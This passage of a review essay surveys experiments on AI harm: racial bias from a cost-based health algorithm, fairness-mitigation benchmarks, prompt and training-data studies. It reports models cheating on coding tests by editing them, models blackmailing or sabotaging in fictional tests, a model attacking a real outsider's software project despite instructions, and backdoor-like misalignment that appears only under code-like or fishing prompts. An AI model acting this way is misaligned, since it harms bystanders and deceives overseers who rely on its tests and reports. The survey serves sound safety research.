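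Checklists could run into the same obstacles, and their effect is even less certain. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies on a fairness checklist that covers a system from first idea to later updates. The practitioners hoped it would give them a legitimate reason to slow down and raise concerns. They also thought it would need to fit their existing routines and have their organisation's support.

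Involving practitioners was a sensible precaution. Researchers who studied airline crashes in the 1980s found that manufacturers had written many cockpit checklists, which airlines seldom adapted, and that pilots missed critical steps because they skipped items that seemed redundant. Developers may be less likely to skip items on a checklist they helped to write, but Madaio and colleagues did not test in their 2020 study whether anyone built a fairer system with theirs. They planned to try it with teams, mainly to collect more feedback on the checklist and on how companies might introduce it.

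## Experiments on how a system's goal is set and by whom

Every engineer in the 2019 trial of representative data was given the same task, predicting maths scores, and the actual scores were on record. Outside the trial, teams often have to choose the goal themselves, and a team that chooses badly can follow every later recommendation and still hurt people. Researchers have tested how goals are set by changing what a model predicts, how people word its instructions, and who writes its rules.

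### Predicting cost in place of illness

The best evidence comes from a real case of the hospital network's problem. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, without using race.

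At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

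Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Black patients were sicker at the same score because they cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for this gap in spending, such as trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Anyone who tested the algorithm separately by race, as most guidance recommends, would have found almost nothing wrong if they had checked its scores only against actual costs.

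An example shows how the proxy label causes harm. Two groups of four patients are equally ill, but hospitals spend $2,000 per condition on patients in group A and $1,200 on patients in group B. The programme has four places.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Yearly cost | Gets a place by cost | Gets a place by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
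| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
| A4 | 1 | $2,000 | No | No |
| B1 | 6 | $7,200 | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | 4 | $4,800 | No | Yes |
| B3 | 3 | $3,600 | No | No |
| B4 | 1 | $1,200 | No | No |

Ranking by cost gives group A three places and group B one, while ranking by illness gives each group two because B2 replaces the healthier A3. When the researchers made similar swaps in the hospital's data until the patients at the threshold were equally ill, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

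### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They tested the models on patients they had left out of the training data.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
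| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since only the label differed, it must have caused the gap between 14.1% and 26.7%. The table also shows that the model trained on illness finds fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Choosing between these models therefore means deciding what the programme is for, and a data scientist can't settle that by looking for the most accurate model.

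The study's best-known figure, an 84% reduction in bias, comes from later work with the manufacturer. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

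The 84% figure is a large improvement in a metric, but it doesn't mean that 84% fewer patients came to harm, because nobody had yet used the retrained model to choose patients. Some improvement was also almost certain, since the test counted chronic conditions and the new label was partly a prediction of health. Recorded illness is itself a proxy label, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file. Even a perfect record of illness wouldn't show whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, which health systems assume when they use these tools.

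The researchers also checked whether doctors had corrected the algorithm's ranking. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness in each band, 26.9%. So the doctors' judgment achieved only a small part of the increase that a better label could have.

After the study, the manufacturer and the researchers began an unpaid collaboration to build an improved version for future release. Writers of guidance, including Chin and colleagues in their principles for health algorithms, have since used the case to argue for more care over what a model predicts. The study is strong evidence for checking the label, but weaker evidence for goal clarification in the usual sense of writing down a purpose. This algorithm already had a clear and sensible purpose, which was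 to find patients with complex health needs, but the developer made a mistake in choosing the data to represent those needs.

### Tasks that demand more than a model can deliver

Even with the right label, a project can be unwise if the task demands more accuracy than any model can supply. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap a mismatch and proposes a way to look for it before anyone writes code. For example, a rough transcript is useful for a voicemail, because the listener can guess the garbled words, but dangerous for a trial. Face recognition works well for unlocking a phone, which only has to compare one face with a saved one, but much worse for picking a suspect out of a crowd in bad light.

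The researchers collected 774 cases, excluding deliberate misuse. Of these, 261 were groups of similar incidents in which an AI system had harmed people, and the rest were ordinary uses of AI in industry and everyday products. From these cases they identified seven factors that make harm more likely, such as poor data, missing information, and errors that are hard to notice or reverse. They turned each factor into a three-by-three grid. One grid plots the model's expected performance against the severity of its errors. If a project combines frequent errors with severe consequences, it falls in the red corner, and the team is supposed to change the idea or drop it.

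A small change to a system's goal is sometimes enough to prevent harm. Saxena and colleagues cite an image recognition system that labelled female doctors as nurses. Its developers could avoid this error without better data or a fairer algorithm by labelling both doctors and nurses "medical professional".

The study diagnoses a problem and proposes a remedy but doesn't test it. About 28 outside researchers, data scientists and designers commented on the grids, and the researchers applied them to six case studies in what they call a preliminary assessment. Someone who has read about a project's failure can easily put it in the red corner. A real test would have teams place new projects on the grids and then track which ones caused harm.

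Such a test would also have to count false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed projects would harm people, and the grids flag 80 of those and 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 18% of the flagged projects would be harmful, and a company that dropped them all would lose 360 harmless ones. Managers would soon stop using the grids unless flagged projects could be made safer as cheaply as the system that confused doctors with nurses was.

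Some of the same researchers have watched professionals make this kind of early choice. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) wanted a process that would let a team compare 10 to 20 ideas in at most two hours, weighing ethical risks alongside cost, feasibility and whether anyone would use the product. The practitioners were open to this and picked out ideas that looked low in risk and high in benefit. This suggests that teams may be willing to adopt such a process, but the researchers distinguish their "design experiments" from scientific ones, and an idea that looks safe at this stage may not be safe once built.

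### Wording an instruction for a language model

People set much of a language model's goal after its release, whenever they type an instruction. This makes experiments easy to run, because researchers can give a model the same task hundreds of times and change only the wording.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines whether models cheat on programming tasks. Programmers usually check code with automatic tests, and a model that can't solve a problem may cheat by rewriting a test or adding a special case that satisfies it. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. A model that followed the description would fail, so any model that passed must have cheated.

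The researchers compared four wordings of the prompt on a set of short, self-contained problems. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to look for faulty tests, stop if it found one, and explain the fault instead of writing code to satisfy it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 92% of the tasks under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from above 85% to 33%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable problems, so the stricter wording seems to have reduced cheating without hurting performance.

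On harder tasks involving large, real software projects, stricter wording reduced cheating far less. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% under a loose instruction to 54% under a strict one, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50%. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

Telling models they could flag a faulty task for a human and stop worked better for some of them. GPT-5's cheating on the harder tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at legitimate work. Making the tests read-only preserved the models' performance on legitimate work and stopped them from editing the tests, but did not stop them from cheating in other ways.

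These rates look alarming partly because every task was impossible. If 2% of a company's real tasks contained a contradictory test, a model that cheats on 54% of those would cheat about 11 times in 1,000 tasks, and one that cheats on 9% would cheat about twice. The reductions may be smaller elsewhere, because Zhong and colleagues arrived at their strict wording by trying many versions to see which produced the least cheating. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The lesson most likely to last is that instructions should include what to do when a task can't be done. If a hospital asks a model to fill in every field of a patient's record and doesn't let it leave any blank, the model may make something up.

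### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Developers can also set goals during training, by showing a model how they want it to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested whether examples of good conduct are enough. They were trying to fix a failure the company had found in its own models. In fictional tests, a model with a strong goal sometimes pursued it by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

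The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI system also explained its values and why the tempting action would be wrong. Training on the best set of these cut misconduct to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

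A different kind of training data also reduced misconduct to about 1%. In these examples a user faced the dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the model gave thoughtful advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one and resembled the tests much less. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

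The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate, broader audit of bad behaviour. Models trained on situations like the tests improved on the tests, but their overall misconduct on the audit did not fall. A model trained on its own safety tests can therefore score excellently without becoming much safer. As with the hospital's cost label, the developer has improved a number that stands in for the outcome that matters.

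It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The researchers told the model that wrote the examples with reasons to oppose deception, follow rules and leave final decisions to humans. Its answers may therefore have differed from the plain ones in tone, caution and care as well as in explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover, and that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. All of the misconduct was fictional, so the study can't show how many real people the training protected.

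### When a model knows better and attacks anyway

An incident in July 2026 is a reason to be less hopeful about instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Any harm would have been unintended, because neither the developer nor the testers wanted an attack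 on an outsider.

The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might simply have misunderstood the task. If so, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Models on long tasks periodically write a summary of their progress and work from it. To the summary from just before the attack, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

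Once the researchers had added about four facts, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

An explicit ban was far more effective than a better description of the situation, but it was not reliable. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The ban might also work better in the user's instructions, where people normally put such limits, than in a summary that the model reads as its own notes. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this but still find the failures concerning.

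Mythos 5 was not unique. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including models from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. When models attacked, they had explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often explained away evidence that an attack would hurt real people. For example, it would notice that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and conclude that the maintainer must be an AI system, although many human programmers keep such files.

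Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these replays. The researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that its conduct was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to trust. A similar doubt applies to the attacks, because the models may have suspected, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The researchers left one OpenAI model out of the comparison because it suspected this too often. However, the original attack was on a real person and took place before any of these replays.

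Sometimes the instructions themselves are wrong. In a separate review, Anthropic described four cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Accurate instructions might have helped, but the replays suggest that they are not a reliable safeguard. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, a change that does not depend on the model's judgment.

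### Letting other people write the rules

In all of these experiments, researchers or developers decided what counted as good behaviour. The survey of 130 practitioners found that companies seldom let outsiders help choose a system's purpose, and the same is largely true of the rules for language models. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, lists contributions from Anthropic colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models, but none from a public vote.

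In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic tested letting the public choose a chatbot's principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the most widely supported proposals into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's, using the same method for both.

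The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that covers characteristics such as age, disability and race. The test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For example, if a story mentions a grandfather and a grandson but doesn't say which of them struggled with a phone, a model asked who did should answer that it can't tell.

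This is one of the few experiments in which public input was the main difference between two systems. It shows that a company can let the public write a model's rules without making the model less capable. It is weaker evidence that participation reduces bias, because the public's principles put more weight on impartiality, and a company could get the same benefit by adding a sentence about impartiality to its own. The experiment also compared only one pair of models and drew on only one group of people. A different thousand Americans might have written rules with a different effect. The reduction in bias was also measured by a test of stereotypes, which is an intermediate outcome rather than a direct measure of harm.

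*WeBuildAI* (2019) gave people more direct control over a narrower decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff had to weigh need against distance for every delivery. The researchers helped donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each build a small model of their own priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing rules. For each donation, every person's model would rank the possible recipients, and the algorithm would combine the rankings by giving each recipient points for its position in each one.

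Suppose five people's models rank three shelters, with two points for first place and one for second. Two models rank them North, Central, South, two rank them South, Central, North, and one ranks them Central, South, North. Central gets six points, South five and North four. Central wins although only one model ranked it first, because no model ranked it last. This way of voting favours recipients that most people find acceptable, which suits a charity whose donors and recipients disagree.

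The researchers ran the finished algorithm on the charity's past donations. It shared food more fairly than the staff had, sending more to poorer areas without making the trips longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. But staff had decided by hand and under time pressure, as well as without the other participants' help, so any consistent algorithm might have done better than they did. To isolate the effect of participation, researchers would need to compare this algorithm with one that experts had designed for the same charity and check which got more food to people who were short of it.

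More recent work has been larger but has not settled this. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its own written rules, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. This shows that public input can change a developer's stated goals, but not whether the changes protect anyone. OpenAI could test that by training one model on the old rules and another on the new, and giving each to a randomly chosen group of users.

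## Experiments on the choice of training data

A system with the right goal can still do harm if it learns from the wrong examples. In the trial with 400 engineers, representative data reduced bias more than reminders or technical guidance did. Other researchers run experiments without engineers, training the same kind of model on different data and comparing the results. They can test many more options this way, but they can't find out whether a busy team would choose the best one.

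### How data causes harm

The training data may include few or no people from some groups. *Bias in medical AI* explains that a model with few examples from a group tends to predict something close to the average for its members, because a few examples aren't enough to distinguish real patterns from coincidences. Its predictions will therefore be worst for unusual patients, who may need attention most.

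Records can also preserve past inequality. In a dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A model that learns from these records will tend to predict low incomes for women, and a bank that used it to choose customers would perpetuate the gap.

Audits have found labelling errors in widely used collections of chest X-rays, according to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*. If a doctor missed a case of pneumonia and recorded the patient as healthy, a model trained on that record learns to miss similar cases.

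Language models learn behavior as well as facts from text. Training on careless advice may lead a model to give careless advice, and training on stories about treacherous machines may lead it to act treacherously.

### Four ways to measure one gap

Researchers who try to correct unfair predictions usually measure success by the gap between two groups, and they can define that gap in several ways. Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 people from each of two groups.

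| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Of these, people who get a loan | 54 | 28 | |
| People who would not repay but get a loan | 12 | 6 | |
| Share of everyone who gets a loan | 66% | 34% | 32 points |
| Share of good borrowers who get a loan | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Share of bad borrowers who get a loan | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Share of people the model gets wrong | 18% | 18% | 0 points |

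The statistical parity difference, or demographic parity gap, compares the groups' chances of a loan among all applicants and is 32 points here. The equal opportunity difference compares only good borrowers and is 20 points. The average odds difference averages the gaps for good and bad borrowers and is also 20 points. The error rate difference is zero, so the model is fair by that metric, although it refuses good borrowers from group B three times as often as those from group A.

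The lender can't always close every gap at once. A model that never made a mistake would lend to 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Three of the metrics would be zero, but the statistical parity difference would still be 20 points. The lender could remove that difference only by refusing some good borrowers or lending to some bad ones.

### How often bias mitigation works

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used these four metrics to compare 17 methods of reducing bias. Each method alters the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. The researchers made eight tasks from five public datasets, including the census records and data on reoffending, credit and medical need. They tried the methods with seven kinds of model and repeated each of the 938 resulting combinations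 50 times.

Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, averaged over the four metrics. The figure was 59% for statistical parity but 24% for the error rate difference. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations. In a quarter of the individual runs, the method worsened both fairness and performance.

A method can close a fairness gap uselessly, by making the model equally bad for everybody. To check for this, the researchers replaced a random selection of each model's predictions with the most common answer. A worthwhile method should lose less performance than this random replacement does for the same gain in fairness. The best method, reweighting, passed this test or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, while the worst did so in 13%.

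Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 310 of the men and 110 of the women have high incomes. If income were unrelated to sex, each group would have 210 high earners. Reweighting therefore counts each high-earning woman as about 1.9 people and each high-earning man as about 0.7. Among low earners, it counts each woman as less than one person and each man as more than one. Reweighting lowers accuracy relatively little, and Chen and colleagues think this is because it doesn't alter anyone's record.

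The frequent loss of accuracy may be partly a measurement problem. The researchers tested each model on records from the dataset it had learned from, which can make a corrected model look worse.

A gap can also close because one group gains, the other loses, or both. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight methods, five of them recent, on the same five datasets. Their 44 tasks combined 11 prediction problems with four kinds of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31% to 63%.

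The researchers then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable decisions rose by only about one percentage point. A lender could make a few extra loans, but the hospital network has a fixed number of places, so giving a place to one patient means denying it to another. The approach may also be illegal where the law forbids different rules for different sexes or races.

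*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares older methods with newer ones that ask a language model to make the prediction, using instructions and examples chosen with fairness in mind. The older methods consistently did better on data in tables.

### Weak baselines and balanced images

Some fairness methods look good because researchers compare them with a badly trained ordinary model. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tried to prevent this by searching for good training settings for every model, including the ordinary one. The work took more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They used four image datasets of faces or people, two of skin lesions, and one of birds.

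Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model. The most dependable improvement came from data augmentation, a general technique that randomly alters the training images, for example by rotating them. It improved performance on the worse-served group in six of the seven datasets and left it unchanged in the other.

Tan and colleagues describe augmentation as consistently improving parity between groups, but the performance gap widened in five of their seven datasets, usually by less than one point, because the better-served group gained more. A developer who looked only at the gap might therefore reject a change that improved the model for both groups.

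Resampling, which balances the data by showing the model rarer kinds of image more often, was less successful. It narrowed the gap in only one dataset, which contained skin lesions from younger and older patients. In the other skin dataset, it made the model better at distinguishing malignant from harmless lesions on both light and dark skin, but the gap between the two groups grew from 2.9 to 3.6 points. These differences are small, and the researchers averaged only five runs, so the results are stronger evidence that resampling is unlikely to narrow gaps much than that it widens them.

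### Adding patients who were missing

New examples can add information that resampling can't, since 20 copies of a photograph still show only one patient. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes a study in which Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology models on a varied set of images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on suitable images narrowed the gap.

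This supports collecting data from under-represented patients when their absence caused the errors, but it doesn't show that doctors who used the improved models caught more cancers. Even identifying who is under-represented can be difficult, because many datasets record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which its designers never meant as a general scale of skin colour.

Reviews of the wider medical literature are more favourable than the evidence justifies. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, examined 35 studies published by November 2022. In 86% of them, the researchers reported that their method had reduced bias. Developers reported success for every method that altered the training data or the training process, which probably reflects what researchers choose to publish more than how well the methods work.

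None of the 35 studies tested a method in real clinical use, and none asked patients or clinicians how large an improvement would have to be to matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that the studies used no common standard of success. They also list the study of the algorithm that ranked patients by cost as one of two that observed no effect, although changing the label in that study greatly reduced the bias.

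Hospitals may also need several methods at once. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research tends not to explore how methods work together. A hospital that reweights its data and then adjusts the model's predictions could correct for the same gap twice.

### Narrow training that spreads

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples, often to make it good at a particular task.

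Training a model on a small set of bad examples can make it behave badly well beyond the subject of those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call such behavior misalignment because it conflicts with what the developer intended.

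*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned, so the errors were responsible. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is worrying because human reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

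The researchers also varied the share of bad examples. Misconduct appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% was insecure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports serious damage to GPT-4o's accuracy and safety with 10% incorrect data. The studies used different data and tests, so a developer can't treat any of these percentages as a safe limit.

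The form of the training text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about subjects such as villains and domination. These pages did not reliably cause broad misconduct, but question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. One plausible reason is that the answers show the assistant itself misbehaving, while the web pages only describe others doing so.

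A model can learn harmful behaviour from a dataset with no bad examples, because it may learn a habit without learning where it applies. For example, telling a nurse about a patient's illness is right on a hospital ward but wrong at a party. For *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on examples that were all acceptable in their original setting, then tested the models in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. In the tests about gender equality, the rate of misconduct rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Checking each training example separately would not have prevented this increase.

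### Repairs that hide the problem

Adding good data often reduces misconduct on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code, this time using secure code, and about 120 examples were enough to reduce its misconduct almost to zero. Mixing good data with bad has had less consistent results. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models still showed significant broad misconduct when half of the training data was ordinary chat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing reduced misconduct only slightly.

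Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave the bad behaviour in place but make it harder to find. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a template that looked like code, 22% were misaligned. Models trained on bad data first and good data afterwards could also pass the standard test but misbehave when a prompt resembled code, even after 10,000 good examples.

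In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These datasets are artificial, but they imitate real training data, which usually contain a few bad examples among many good ones. Adding good data is still worthwhile because it removed most of the misconduct in ordinary conversation, but finding no misconduct on ordinary questions is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

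### Adding and removing pretraining text

Researchers can seldom experiment on pretraining because each run is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) could afford several runs because they used small models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Their paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, examines whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that behave badly.

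Researchers trained one model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. For a second model, they removed most text about AI by replacing about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. They had based the artificial documents on some of these situations and used the rest only for testing.

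| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to new situations.

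After further training, the model trained on the good examples averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. On easy science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74%. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

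### What filters throw away

Removing a subject from the training text can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the gap remained even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. But the models could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt. A filter like this would also make a model less useful to virology students.

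Filtering by keywords alone removes a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues found that a list of suspicious keywords flagged 9.4% of the documents for the last stage of training, and that a second program cleared nearly half of those. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so large developers have little reason to rely on keywords alone.

Crude filters often harm minorities most. African American Language, a variety of English, is already scarce in pretraining text, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that an older list of banned words removed a disproportionate amount of it. Filters for "quality" tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Programs that identify a document's language can also reject minority dialects that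 they fail to recognise. Filters meant to protect people from abuse could therefore produce a model that handles their language less well.

Quality filters don't reliably remove abuse, because hateful documents can be well written. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested several and found that most of the harmful text remained.

Some exposure to harmful text may even help. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on some toxic text produced more toxic language at first but were easier to correct with later training. Too much toxic text could reverse this advantage. One explanation is that a model has to recognise abuse before it can learn to avoid it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a compromise between keeping unsafe text and deleting it, in which a language model rewrites the text to explain why it is dangerous.

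### Whether the gains last

Improving a pretrained model helps only if the improvement survives later training. Tice and colleagues therefore gave their four models the same further training, which included examples of safe conduct. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which resembles the finding about toxic text.

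Developers may be able to get most of this benefit without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the good documents only at the very end of pretraining reduced misaligned choices to 15% after further training without that instruction, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout. But the good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on bad examples, so a company that releases a well-behaved model for others to fine-tune can't assume it will stay well behaved.

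Experience with larger models also suggests caution. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations like those in a test. Its score on the test improved, but its behavior in a broader audit did not.

Developers can look for such failures by writing test questions that resemble different parts of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had added the poisonous fish recipes to the training data themselves. A company that trains on billions of documents doesn't know which of them caused its model to behave badly, so it may not find the question that reveals the problem until a user asks it.

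## Experiments on explanations and human oversight

Even a system with the right goal and good data will make mistakes, and guidance usually relies on users to catch them. It recommends that developers show users how the system reached its output and that a person make the final decision. Researchers can test both recommendations fairly easily by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

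In these experiments, transparency means showing something to the person who is about to act on a prediction. None of them tested the separate measure of publishing information for regulators, buyers and researchers, as companies in the transparency index do.

### A formula anyone can read

The simplest way to make a model transparent is to use a formula people can work out by hand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments.

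The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group worked without a model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The models made nearly identical predictions, so these groups differed mainly in what they saw. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its answer.

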